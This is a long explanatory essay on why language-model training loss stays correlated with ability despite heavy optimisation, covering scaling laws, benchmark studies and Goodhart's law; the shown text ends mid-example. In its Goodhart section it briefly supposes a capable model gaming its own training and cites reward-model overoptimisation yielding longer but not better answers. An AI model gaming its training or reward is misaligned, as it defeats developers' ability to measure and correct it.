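# Training loss as a proxy for ability: why the two stay correlated, and why that is surprising

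## Training loss and what it stands in for

Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, and developers train models by reducing it. It is among the most heavily optimised numbers in AI, but people care about it only as a way to get models that answer questions and write working programs. Heavily optimised measures often stop being good proxies for what people want, yet models with lower loss still tend to be more able.

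In this debate, the loss is called a *proxy*, meaning the quantity people measure and optimise, and ability is called the *goal*, meaning what they want.

### How the loss works

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it takes in the tokens so far and puts a probability on each token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that went to the token which actually came next. Training loss, or cross-entropy, is the average over all T positions:

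L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens that turn out to be correct. The three losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079 nats, so the mean is 1.386 nats, or 2 bits. The exponential of the mean loss in nats is the perplexity, which is 4 here. The model did as well as one that spread its probability evenly over four candidates each time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a mean loss of about 10.8 nats.

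Training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 nats on that token, while one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. In the long run, the model whose probabilities match the real frequencies has the lowest average loss. Loss per token is comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, since longer tokens contain more to predict, so comparisons across model families often use loss per byte.

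### The part that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. If the next token in some context is A three times in four and B otherwise, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.562 nats, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 0.5 to each has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Of that, 0.562 is *irreducible loss*, and the remaining 0.131 is the *KL divergence*, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities.

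The same split holds for any text. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. Because −ln q equals −ln p plus ln(p/q), averaging over contexts gives

L = average entropy of p + average KL(p‖q)

where the entropy of p is the expected loss of a predictor that knows p. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from this identity. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out, so the entropy term is a floor. It is not a constant of the language, though. It depends on which text one measures and on how much preceding context the model can see, since extra context never makes the next token less predictable on average.

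Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also interpret the reducible loss, the part above the floor. If a model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time, its reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the model does not use. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each token at its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but would leave nearly all of that information unused.

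### Scaling laws

Nobody can observe the floor directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. Researchers estimate it from *scaling laws*, which are fitted curves relating loss or performance to model size, data or computing power. Kaplan and colleagues, who made these curves central to the field, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates from the same graphs that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took about a million times as much compute.

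Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The original fit put E at 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and put E at 1.82.

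That gap substantially changes the estimate of how much loss is reducible. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original fit predicts a loss of about 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible. The corrected fit predicts a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Newer work has not settled the floor's value. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measure in nats per byte, use a floor of 0.317 within a range of 0.260 to 0.334, and call this uncertainty their most important limitation.

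Most of a good model's loss is noise that no model could predict, so the distance between the loss and that floor is a better guide to ability than the loss itself. On the corrected fit, a drop from 2.00 to 1.97 nats is 1.5% of the total loss but about a sixth of what remained to be learned. Kaplan and colleagues imagine appending random tokens to every passage, which would raise the loss by a constant without making the models worse at anything. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports something similar in image models. Their prediction loss had begun to flatten near its floor, but when the team retrained them to classify pictures, performance kept improving with model size.

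Scaling laws are observed regularities rather than theorems, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that their slopes can differ between regimes. The Chinchilla formula fits its own data well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute used in the fitted runs. It is still unclear why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Part of the pattern may come from the loss measure itself. *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (2020), a tentative blog post, argues that estimating a coin's bias under logarithmic loss produces diminishing returns even without a neural network.

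### From loss to usefulness

Several measures lie between the training loss and a model that somebody finds useful, and each stands in for the next:

training loss → validation loss → benchmark score → usefulness in practice

Validation loss is the same quantity as training loss, measured on text that the model did not train on. Training loss can fall below validation loss when a model memorises its training text. The two usually stay close in large runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This is because most of the text is new to the model when its loss is measured. Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated data, so they could treat their smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of loss on unseen text. The link also held when Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia. Loss on the new material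 was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with loss on web pages.

The puzzle mainly concerns the next link, from validation loss to *downstream performance*, which is how well a model does on tasks other than the prediction task it was trained on. The definition of the loss doesn't guarantee that a model with lower loss will do better on these tasks. The loss is an average in which every token counts equally, while a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens and one of them carries the answer. Improving the prediction of that token by a full nat, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7, lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats. Slightly better guesses at punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

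Kaplan's team saw the gap and left open whether further gains in loss would carry over to relevant language tasks. Four years later, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) still noted that scaling laws mostly predict loss, whereas people usually compare models on tasks. Villalobos reviewed dozens of papers in *Scaling laws literature review* (2023) and concluded that loss on the training task is predictable across many architectures. Downstream performance followed that loss closely when the two tasks were similar, but the details of architecture and training settings mattered much more when the tasks differed a lot. The strength of the relation in today's models depends on the task and has to be measured.

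Benchmarks are themselves only proxies for usefulness. Before release, developers also put a model through post-training, the later stages that adjust its behaviour, so two models with the same pretraining loss can become very different products. Nor does usefulness need to change in proportion to the technical measures. Forethought suggests that real-world impact may scale much better with resources than those measures do.

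### Two optimisers

Two processes push the loss down, and they work on different things.

Gradient descent works within a single training run. The software computes the loss on a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it repeats the process with the next batch. A standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 250,000 such steps, each on a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion predictions, even though the models were tiny by present standards.

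Researchers also optimise for low loss. They try out architectures, training settings and data mixtures, keep whatever lowers the loss, and use it in the next model. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues used the losses of their 400 smaller models to decide how large to make Chinchilla for a given amount of compute and how much text to train it on. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute, on a large range of downstream tasks.

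Software can now do some of this work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent the training code of a small language model and a metric to improve. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the agent edits the code, trains the model for at most five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the metric improves. It found about 20 changes that lowered validation loss, and Karpathy then applied them to a model twice as deep. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, March 2026) reported 110 code changes in 12 hours.

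A proxy could fail through either process. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the average loss, which in principle could be skill at reproducing the boilerplate of web pages. Researchers could keep a design because it predicts common text slightly better, even though it weakens an ability that tasks need but that barely affects the average. Their choices also make validation loss less independent. No model trains on the validation text, but after hundreds of decisions based on it, the remaining designs may suit that particular text. Changing the data mixture can also mislead, since a model trained on repetitive documents will show a low training loss because those documents are easier to predict. Comparing mixtures fairly requires a fixed validation set, and which data look good then depends on the set chosen.

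Researchers can consider more than the loss that gradient descent minimizes. Hoffmann and colleagues switched to AdamW, another variant of gradient descent, because it improved both the loss and the results on downstream tasks. Developers also accept a higher loss to get a smaller model that costs less to run. The Chinchilla recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers go far past that ratio for this reason. These choices complicate the puzzle, because if researchers reject changes that improve the loss but hurt the tasks, their selection accounts for some of the agreement between loss and ability among published models.

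### Why anyone expected the two to part

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the familiar wording to Strathern in 1997 and the original idea to Goodhart. Its example is colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. How badly a proxy fails should depend on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly people or algorithms have selected for a good score. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail and concludes that AI is especially exposed because it optimises so much more powerfully.

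By that standard, training loss should be a poor proxy for ability, and some writers find it surprising that the two stay correlated. Others expect the correlation, because predicting varied text well requires much of the knowledge and skill needed for the tasks used to measure ability. A third explanation is that the correlation mostly reflects scale. Larger models trained on more text have lower loss and greater ability, and neither need cause the other.

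## How closely loss tracks ability

Three papers from early 2024, each comparing a different kind of model, found a very strong correlation between loss and ability. Later work has found that the correlation holds well for averages over many tasks but often does not hold for a single task.

### The 2024 studies

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The models differed in size, in the amount of training text (5 to 640 tokens per parameter) and in its source, which was one of three public corpora called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They shared a tokenizer and a general design. The team measured each model's validation loss on C4 and its average error rate on 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and resolving ambiguous pronouns. The average error followed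 the formula

Err = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where L is the validation loss and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. A model with a very high loss has an error rate of about ε, and k × exp(−γL) is the amount by which a better model beats that. If γ were 1, every drop of 0.1 nats would increase this amount by about 10.5%, so each drop in loss would bring a slightly larger gain in accuracy than the one before.

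A simple case shows why the curve might be exponential. Suppose a task requires ℓ tokens in a row to be exactly right, and the model's loss on each of them is L. The model succeeds with probability exp(−ℓL). With five tokens, it succeeds 8% of the time at a loss of 0.5 nats per token and 14% of the time at 0.4 nats. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is their formula with ε and k set to 1 and γ set to ℓ. Real tasks are more complicated, so their formula leaves all three constants free.

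They then fitted the formula to six small models and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute as the six together. The prediction was within 0.05% of the true error rate for the version trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb. The 0.05% was probably partly luck, because the gap grew to 10.64% when the team left the largest of the six models out of the fit. The choice of tasks also helped. The team kept only the tasks, from a pool of 46, on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points or more above chance, which removed tasks too hard for small models. They report that adding harder tasks did not invalidate the results.

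Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed and varied only model size and training length. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against training loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the Spearman rank correlation was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. The weakest correlation was −0.804, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

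The points behind these figures are successive snapshots of only three training runs. Loss and scores both improve during a run, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, that the team trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results also fell largely on shared curves, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. The team found the same pattern in most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models, except that the largest did worse early in training than smaller ones with the same loss.

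On four of the 12 tasks, though, performance stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's tokenizer and mixture of text, but the pattern matters more widely, because anyone who had seen only the models with loss above the threshold would have concluded that loss was unrelated to scores on these tasks. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

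In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models that came from many organisations and differed in size, tokenizer, training data and sometimes architecture. To make the comparison fair, they measured loss in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context. They measured it on recent web pages, code from GitHub and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then compared the loss on each kind of text with average benchmark scores in the matching area: knowledge and common sense, coding, or mathematics.

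The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was about −0.95 in each area. Across all three areas together it was −0.93, and a model's average score typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. Single benchmarks correlated nearly as strongly, at −0.95 for TriviaQA and −0.88 for HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene. The team had not expected such strong correlations from single benchmarks, because scores on one benchmark are usually noisy.

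The team excluded the Qwen models from the mathematics fit because they scored better than their loss predicted and a separate check suggested that they had been trained on the benchmark questions. Removing these outliers was reasonable, but it also strengthened the correlation. The DeepSeek-Coder models likewise scored much better at coding than their loss predicted. The team suspected that these models had been trained on similar tasks, but had no way to check and kept them in. The team also studied only well-trained models, because weaker ones gave noisy scores.

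Huang and colleagues fitted a straight line, whereas Gadre's formula is an exponential curve. Both can be right, since a gentle exponential looks almost straight over a small range of losses. It is less clear whether one straight line suits every subject. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relation found in ordinary language carries over to code, which has strict syntax and leaves no room for ambiguity.

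### Averages and single tasks

Gadre's formula was much less accurate for individual tasks than for the average across tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4, the forecast of the average error was almost exact, but the forecast for HellaSwag was off by 80% of the true value. If the true error rate had been 30%, for example, the forecast would have been 54% or 6%. Gadre and colleagues list forecasts for four individual tasks with each of the three corpora, and these were off by 2% to 82% of the true value.

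Averages are smoother partly because random errors cancel out. A model that gets 60% of questions right has a standard error of about 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions, but only about 0.5 points on the average of 17 such tests. Random error of this size is too small to account for a miss of 80%. The more important reason is probably that tasks improve at different stages. Accuracy on each of ten tasks might jump from 25% to 75%, the first when the loss reaches 3.0 nats, the next at 2.9, and so on down to 2.1. The average would then climb by a steady 5 points for each 0.1 nats that the loss falls, even though no single task improves gradually.

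The loss may be smooth for the same reason, since it is itself an average over tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) splits validation loss into a separate curve for each token in its context, and considers three explanations for the smooth power law. The overall dynamics of training, such as the learning schedule, could produce it. The loss on every token could follow its own power law. Or, as the title suggests, models could learn different tokens at different points. If this third explanation is right, the average loss cannot show which tokens a model has just learned, or which tasks they matter for.

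Averages can also hide tasks that get worse. If accuracy rises by ten points on one task and falls by four on another, the average still goes up by three. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common such cases are in Gadre's full pool of 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

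Predictability is a stricter requirement than correlation. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores jump suddenly fails that requirement, even if every low-loss model does better on it than every high-loss model. Nearly all of Gadre's models were small, with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for them. The share of irregular tasks could well be lower among larger models. Still, irregular tasks were easy to find among popular benchmarks, so it isn't safe to assume that scores on a new task will follow the loss.

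A task that looks predictable in one study may not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in DataDecide, a public collection of training runs by Magnusson and colleagues, and found that three behaved differently in the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, changed direction in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The studies differed in model architecture and question format, among other things, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA offered fewer answer choices.

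### The text used to measure loss

Lourie and colleagues used Gadre's models to show how much the choice of validation text matters. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better at HellaSwag than expected from their loss. C4 is filtered English web text, so models trained on it have a high loss on code, which has little to do with whether they can continue an everyday scene.

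On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, which training corpus looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, and C4 looked better when loss was measured on code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

Huang and colleagues had found a milder version of this. The correlation became much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. For maths problems that models solve by writing short programs, scores correlated more strongly with loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with loss on either alone. The amount of text mattered less, and the correlation stopped improving after about 3 million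 characters.

The strong correlations therefore come from loss on text that resembles the tasks, and a single general loss figure correlates less strongly. Because the choice of text matters, a researcher could try many validation texts and pick the one whose loss best fits the benchmark scores. Huang's team matched text to tasks only by broad subject, so such selection probably doesn't explain their result.

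### What multiple-choice scores hide

Some of the noise on single tasks comes from how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this step by step for 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They compared scores with training compute rather than with loss, but the same steps would affect a comparison with loss.

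Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The benchmark then rescales the probabilities of only the listed options so that they add up to one. It marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability and wrong otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose steadily with compute, and the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to the available options reduced that share to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

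Wrong options weaken the link between loss and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has more than 0.4, it gets the question wrong. Wrong options also tend to become more probable as models grow. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.02 to 0.08 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The model's loss falls, but it now gets a question wrong that it used to get right. This could happen when a model learns what kind of answer is needed before it learns which answer is correct.

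Averaging over questions removes random noise but not necessarily this problem. Whether a shift in probability changes the score depends on which option was ahead and by how much, so the effects need not cancel.

The scoring method only partly explains why ability seems to improve abruptly, because choosing the correct answer over a plausible wrong one is a large part of what people want from a model. Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities and changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score was hardly more predictable than the rescaled probabilities, because it also depends on the wrong options.

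### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much they have trained on a particular kind of test. A developer who includes many multiple-choice questions in the training data may raise a model's benchmark scores without changing its average loss much. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the benchmark's training examples before testing them on it, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The original models came from six families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

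Without this preparation, the benchmarks often ranked models differently. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means (ignoring ties) that they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average correlation between NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, and the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

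When Zhang and colleagues tested models from different families before fine-tuning them, perplexity was a poor guide to benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, the rankings by perplexity and by benchmark score agreed well. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, even perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted the scores after it. So fine-tuning had not simply created the agreement by making the models more alike.

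This suggests that loss is a better guide to what a model could do with some practice than to what it can do without it. This may help explain why Huang's team found such a strong correlation across model families when Zhang's team, which tested models as they were, did not. Huang's team used only base models, averaged scores over benchmarks and tried to limit the effect of uneven practice. On MMLU, for instance, they showed models the question without the options, so that experience with the multiple-choice format would matter less.

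The fine-tuning method only works for benchmarks that come with training examples, and the team dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for training examples by using reinforcement learning at test time. This also made the rankings more consistent on three maths benchmarks.

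Models with different losses can perform about equally well after fine-tuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared small models trained on data spread across many separate holders with one trained on pooled data. Their test perplexities were clearly different, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and their ranking did not match their ranking by perplexity. Perplexity and GLUE scores were more closely correlated when the researchers fine-tuned only the final part of each model, which leaves more of the original differences in place. These models are weak evidence about capable ones, because they had only 16 million parameters and at least one had a perplexity of 247, or a loss of about 5.5 nats.

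### Predictors that beat the average loss

If the average loss leaves out information that matters for particular tasks, a method that uses it should better predict performance on those tasks. For example, two models have the same average loss of 1 nat if one has a loss of 1 on every token and the other has 0.2 on half the tokens and 1.8 on the rest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a small neural network that can distinguish such models. It takes in the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text, along with the model's scores on a task so far, and predicts its later scores on that task.

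The team trained the network on public records of 144 training runs from DataDecide. They then gave it the task scores from the first 20% of new runs and had it predict the rest. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve from average loss to accuracy for each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though the team gave it the true future loss. A real forecaster would have to estimate that loss.

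The comparison between versions of the network is more informative than the main result. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, on the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues report results for every method. The column for all ten is the unweighted mean of their figures.

| Method | Information used about loss | All ten | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the task's average score in the training data | None | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
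| Logistic curve | True future average loss | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Network with past scores only | None | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Network with past scores and average probability | Average over tokens | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Network with past scores and token probabilities | Each token separately | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Average loss does contain information about individual tasks, since the logistic curve beats guessing. A network given only the model's early scores on the task, and no losses, did better still, though the comparison is uneven because the logistic curve did not have those scores. Adding token probabilities improved the network's predictions on all ten benchmarks, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Giving it the average probability made its predictions worse overall. The network could in principle have ignored the average, so this probably reflects how it was built and trained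 as well as how little the average added.

The logistic curve's error was also about four times as large on model families it had not been fitted to as on new runs of familiar models. Loss and accuracy can be closely related within each family even if the same loss corresponds to different scores in different families. This matters for developers who use small experiments to choose between designs. The network ranked competing designs correctly 76.6% of the time, and the reported improvement implies about 64% for logistic curves.

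Other researchers have looked for measures closer to the tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns along an expert's solution, instead of its loss on general text. A similar earlier method, rBridge, weights tokens according to a stronger model's probabilities. The 2026 paper applies its metrics to graduate-level science and olympiad programming, and notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tested on such reasoning problems.

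Benchmark accuracy can also be predicted directly from training compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does this and finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. This works within one training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) covers models from many developers and describes forecasts of task performance as much noisier than forecasts of loss, partly because post-training can change a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the best performance that models can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average.

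### How the range of models affects the correlation

A correlation coefficient depends on how different the models are as well as on how tightly loss and ability are linked. This explains one of the differences between Gadre's results and DataDecide's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend across a wide range of losses, but the losses of DataDecide's models were too similar to show one.

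Huang's correlation of −0.93 and typical error of 3.1 points imply that the models' average scores had a standard deviation of about 8.4 points, and that most of this variation tracked loss. In a group of similar models whose losses predict scores with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same 3.1 points of scatter would weaken the correlation to about −0.54. Loss would predict each model's score as accurately as before, but it would often put two models in the wrong order. Developers usually have to choose between designs with similar losses, as in this second group.

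These comparisons also stop at a 72-billion-parameter model from 2023, and their benchmarks are mostly short questions that today's best models answer easily. Within these limits, lower loss reliably accompanies better average performance when models differ widely in scale. The correlation is much less consistent on single tasks, and weaker still when the models are similar or the loss is measured on unrelated text.

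## The case that the correlation is surprising

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI safety researchers David Manheim and Abram Demski disagreed about how valuable a lower loss is. Ord had argued in *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought, that the returns to scaling are very poor. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss and calculated from Kaplan and colleagues' graphs that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 10% improvement takes almost seven times as much compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast.

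Manheim replied that it is hard to see how things could be otherwise. Some of the loss is irreducible, and reducing some of the rest takes a great deal of compute. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The list's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows, which becomes far harder as the primes get longer. People also write essays and computer programs out of order, revising the opening once they know the ending. The text itself may therefore be why lowering an already low loss takes so much compute, and if so, the difficulty doesn't show that scaling is a poor method.

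Another problem, according to Demski, is that loss is only loosely tied to the abilities people care about. A model with extremely low loss must be extremely good at imitating many kinds of patterns, but a moderate improvement in loss guarantees much less. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to do innovative neuroscience research. He also thought that press reports of an AI slowdown in 2024 had mixed up three things that could each happen without the others: loss falling more slowly than the scaling laws predicted, other measures improving more slowly, and new models seeming less impressive to the people who built them.

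Manheim agreed, and added that it is surprising how much loss and ability correlate, given how heavily developers have optimised the loss. His remark combines the argument that an average over tokens can miss the abilities that matter with the argument that optimisation should widen any gap between a proxy and its goal.

### Why an average can miss a skill

Suppose one token in 1,000 tests a skill, such as carrying a digit in a long sum. A model goes from usually failing at this skill to usually succeeding, as the probability it gives to the right token rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 2.303 to 0.105 nats, a drop of 2.197. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the drop is only 0.0022 nats, or about 0.1% of Chinchilla's loss.

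By the same arithmetic, the loss can fall while the skill disappears. If the probability on that token dropped back from 0.9 to 0.1 but the model gave every other correct token a 0.3% higher probability, the mean loss would still go down. A fall from 2.00 to 1.97 nats could come from learning about 14 such skills, or from learning none of them.

Measurement error makes small changes even harder to see. If losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the mean over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.002 nats, about as large as the whole gain from the skill. Testing both models on the same text can remove much of this error, but researchers would still need to know which tokens to look at to tell that the model had learned to carry digits.

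Training also puts little pressure on rare skills. The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* points out that training prioritizes common patterns because learning them reduces the loss most, and that many of the patterns a model learns don't interest people.

The averaging argument works for any one skill but not for all of them together. If each of 1,000 skills affected one token in 1,000, a fall of half a nat in the mean loss would require large gains on many of them. So the argument makes it surprising that particular rare and valuable skills improve as the loss falls, but it gives much less reason to be surprised that average performance over many tasks does.

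### Four ways a proxy can fail

The other argument depends on how optimisation affects a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and instead accepts every option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They describe four ways this can go wrong, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could in principle affect training loss.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. The design with the lowest validation loss out of several hundred is probably a good one, but some of its lead may come from predicting punctuation better or from fitting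 the validation text by chance. Its ability will then be somewhat lower than its loss suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact proxy can avoid this effect.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Another is that the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop matching the damage the wind does. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and considers the extremal case harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

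Training loss might stop tracking ability as it nears its irreducible floor. A model that moves from 4 nats to 3 may be learning grammar and common facts, which help with almost any task. Once it has learned those, further reductions may come from learning material such as Manheim's lists of prime factors, or from guessing which of two equivalent phrases an author preferred. Loss would then keep falling as the scaling law predicts, but the abilities people want would stop improving.

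*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and thereby breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises scores without improving what students know. Less obviously, teaching general test-taking skills may weaken the correlation between two different tests, because it raises scores on both but removes one reason why the same students did well on both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how an AI trained on human ratings could produce longer answers without producing better ones, if length and quality were correlated only because informative answers tend to be long.

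Loss is easy to manipulate. Splitting every token into two would halve the mean loss per token without improving the predictions, and adding the validation text to the training data would lower the validation loss without a matching gain in ability. Researchers guard against both tricks, which helps explain why published losses remain informative.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals, like the rat catchers of Hanoi. If a supplier of training data knew that a developer would judge the data by validation loss, the supplier could slip in documents that resemble the validation text. A capable model might in theory game its own training, but the 2022 paper describes the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies.

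An extremal failure could stop ability from rising at all, whereas regressional error alone may only make the loss slightly overstate ability.

### What happens when the errors are normal

The regressional case can be mild, as a simple example shows. Suppose that ability G follows a standard normal distribution across a large set of candidate models, and that the proxy is M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of G and also standard normal. For training loss, M would be the rescaled loss with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

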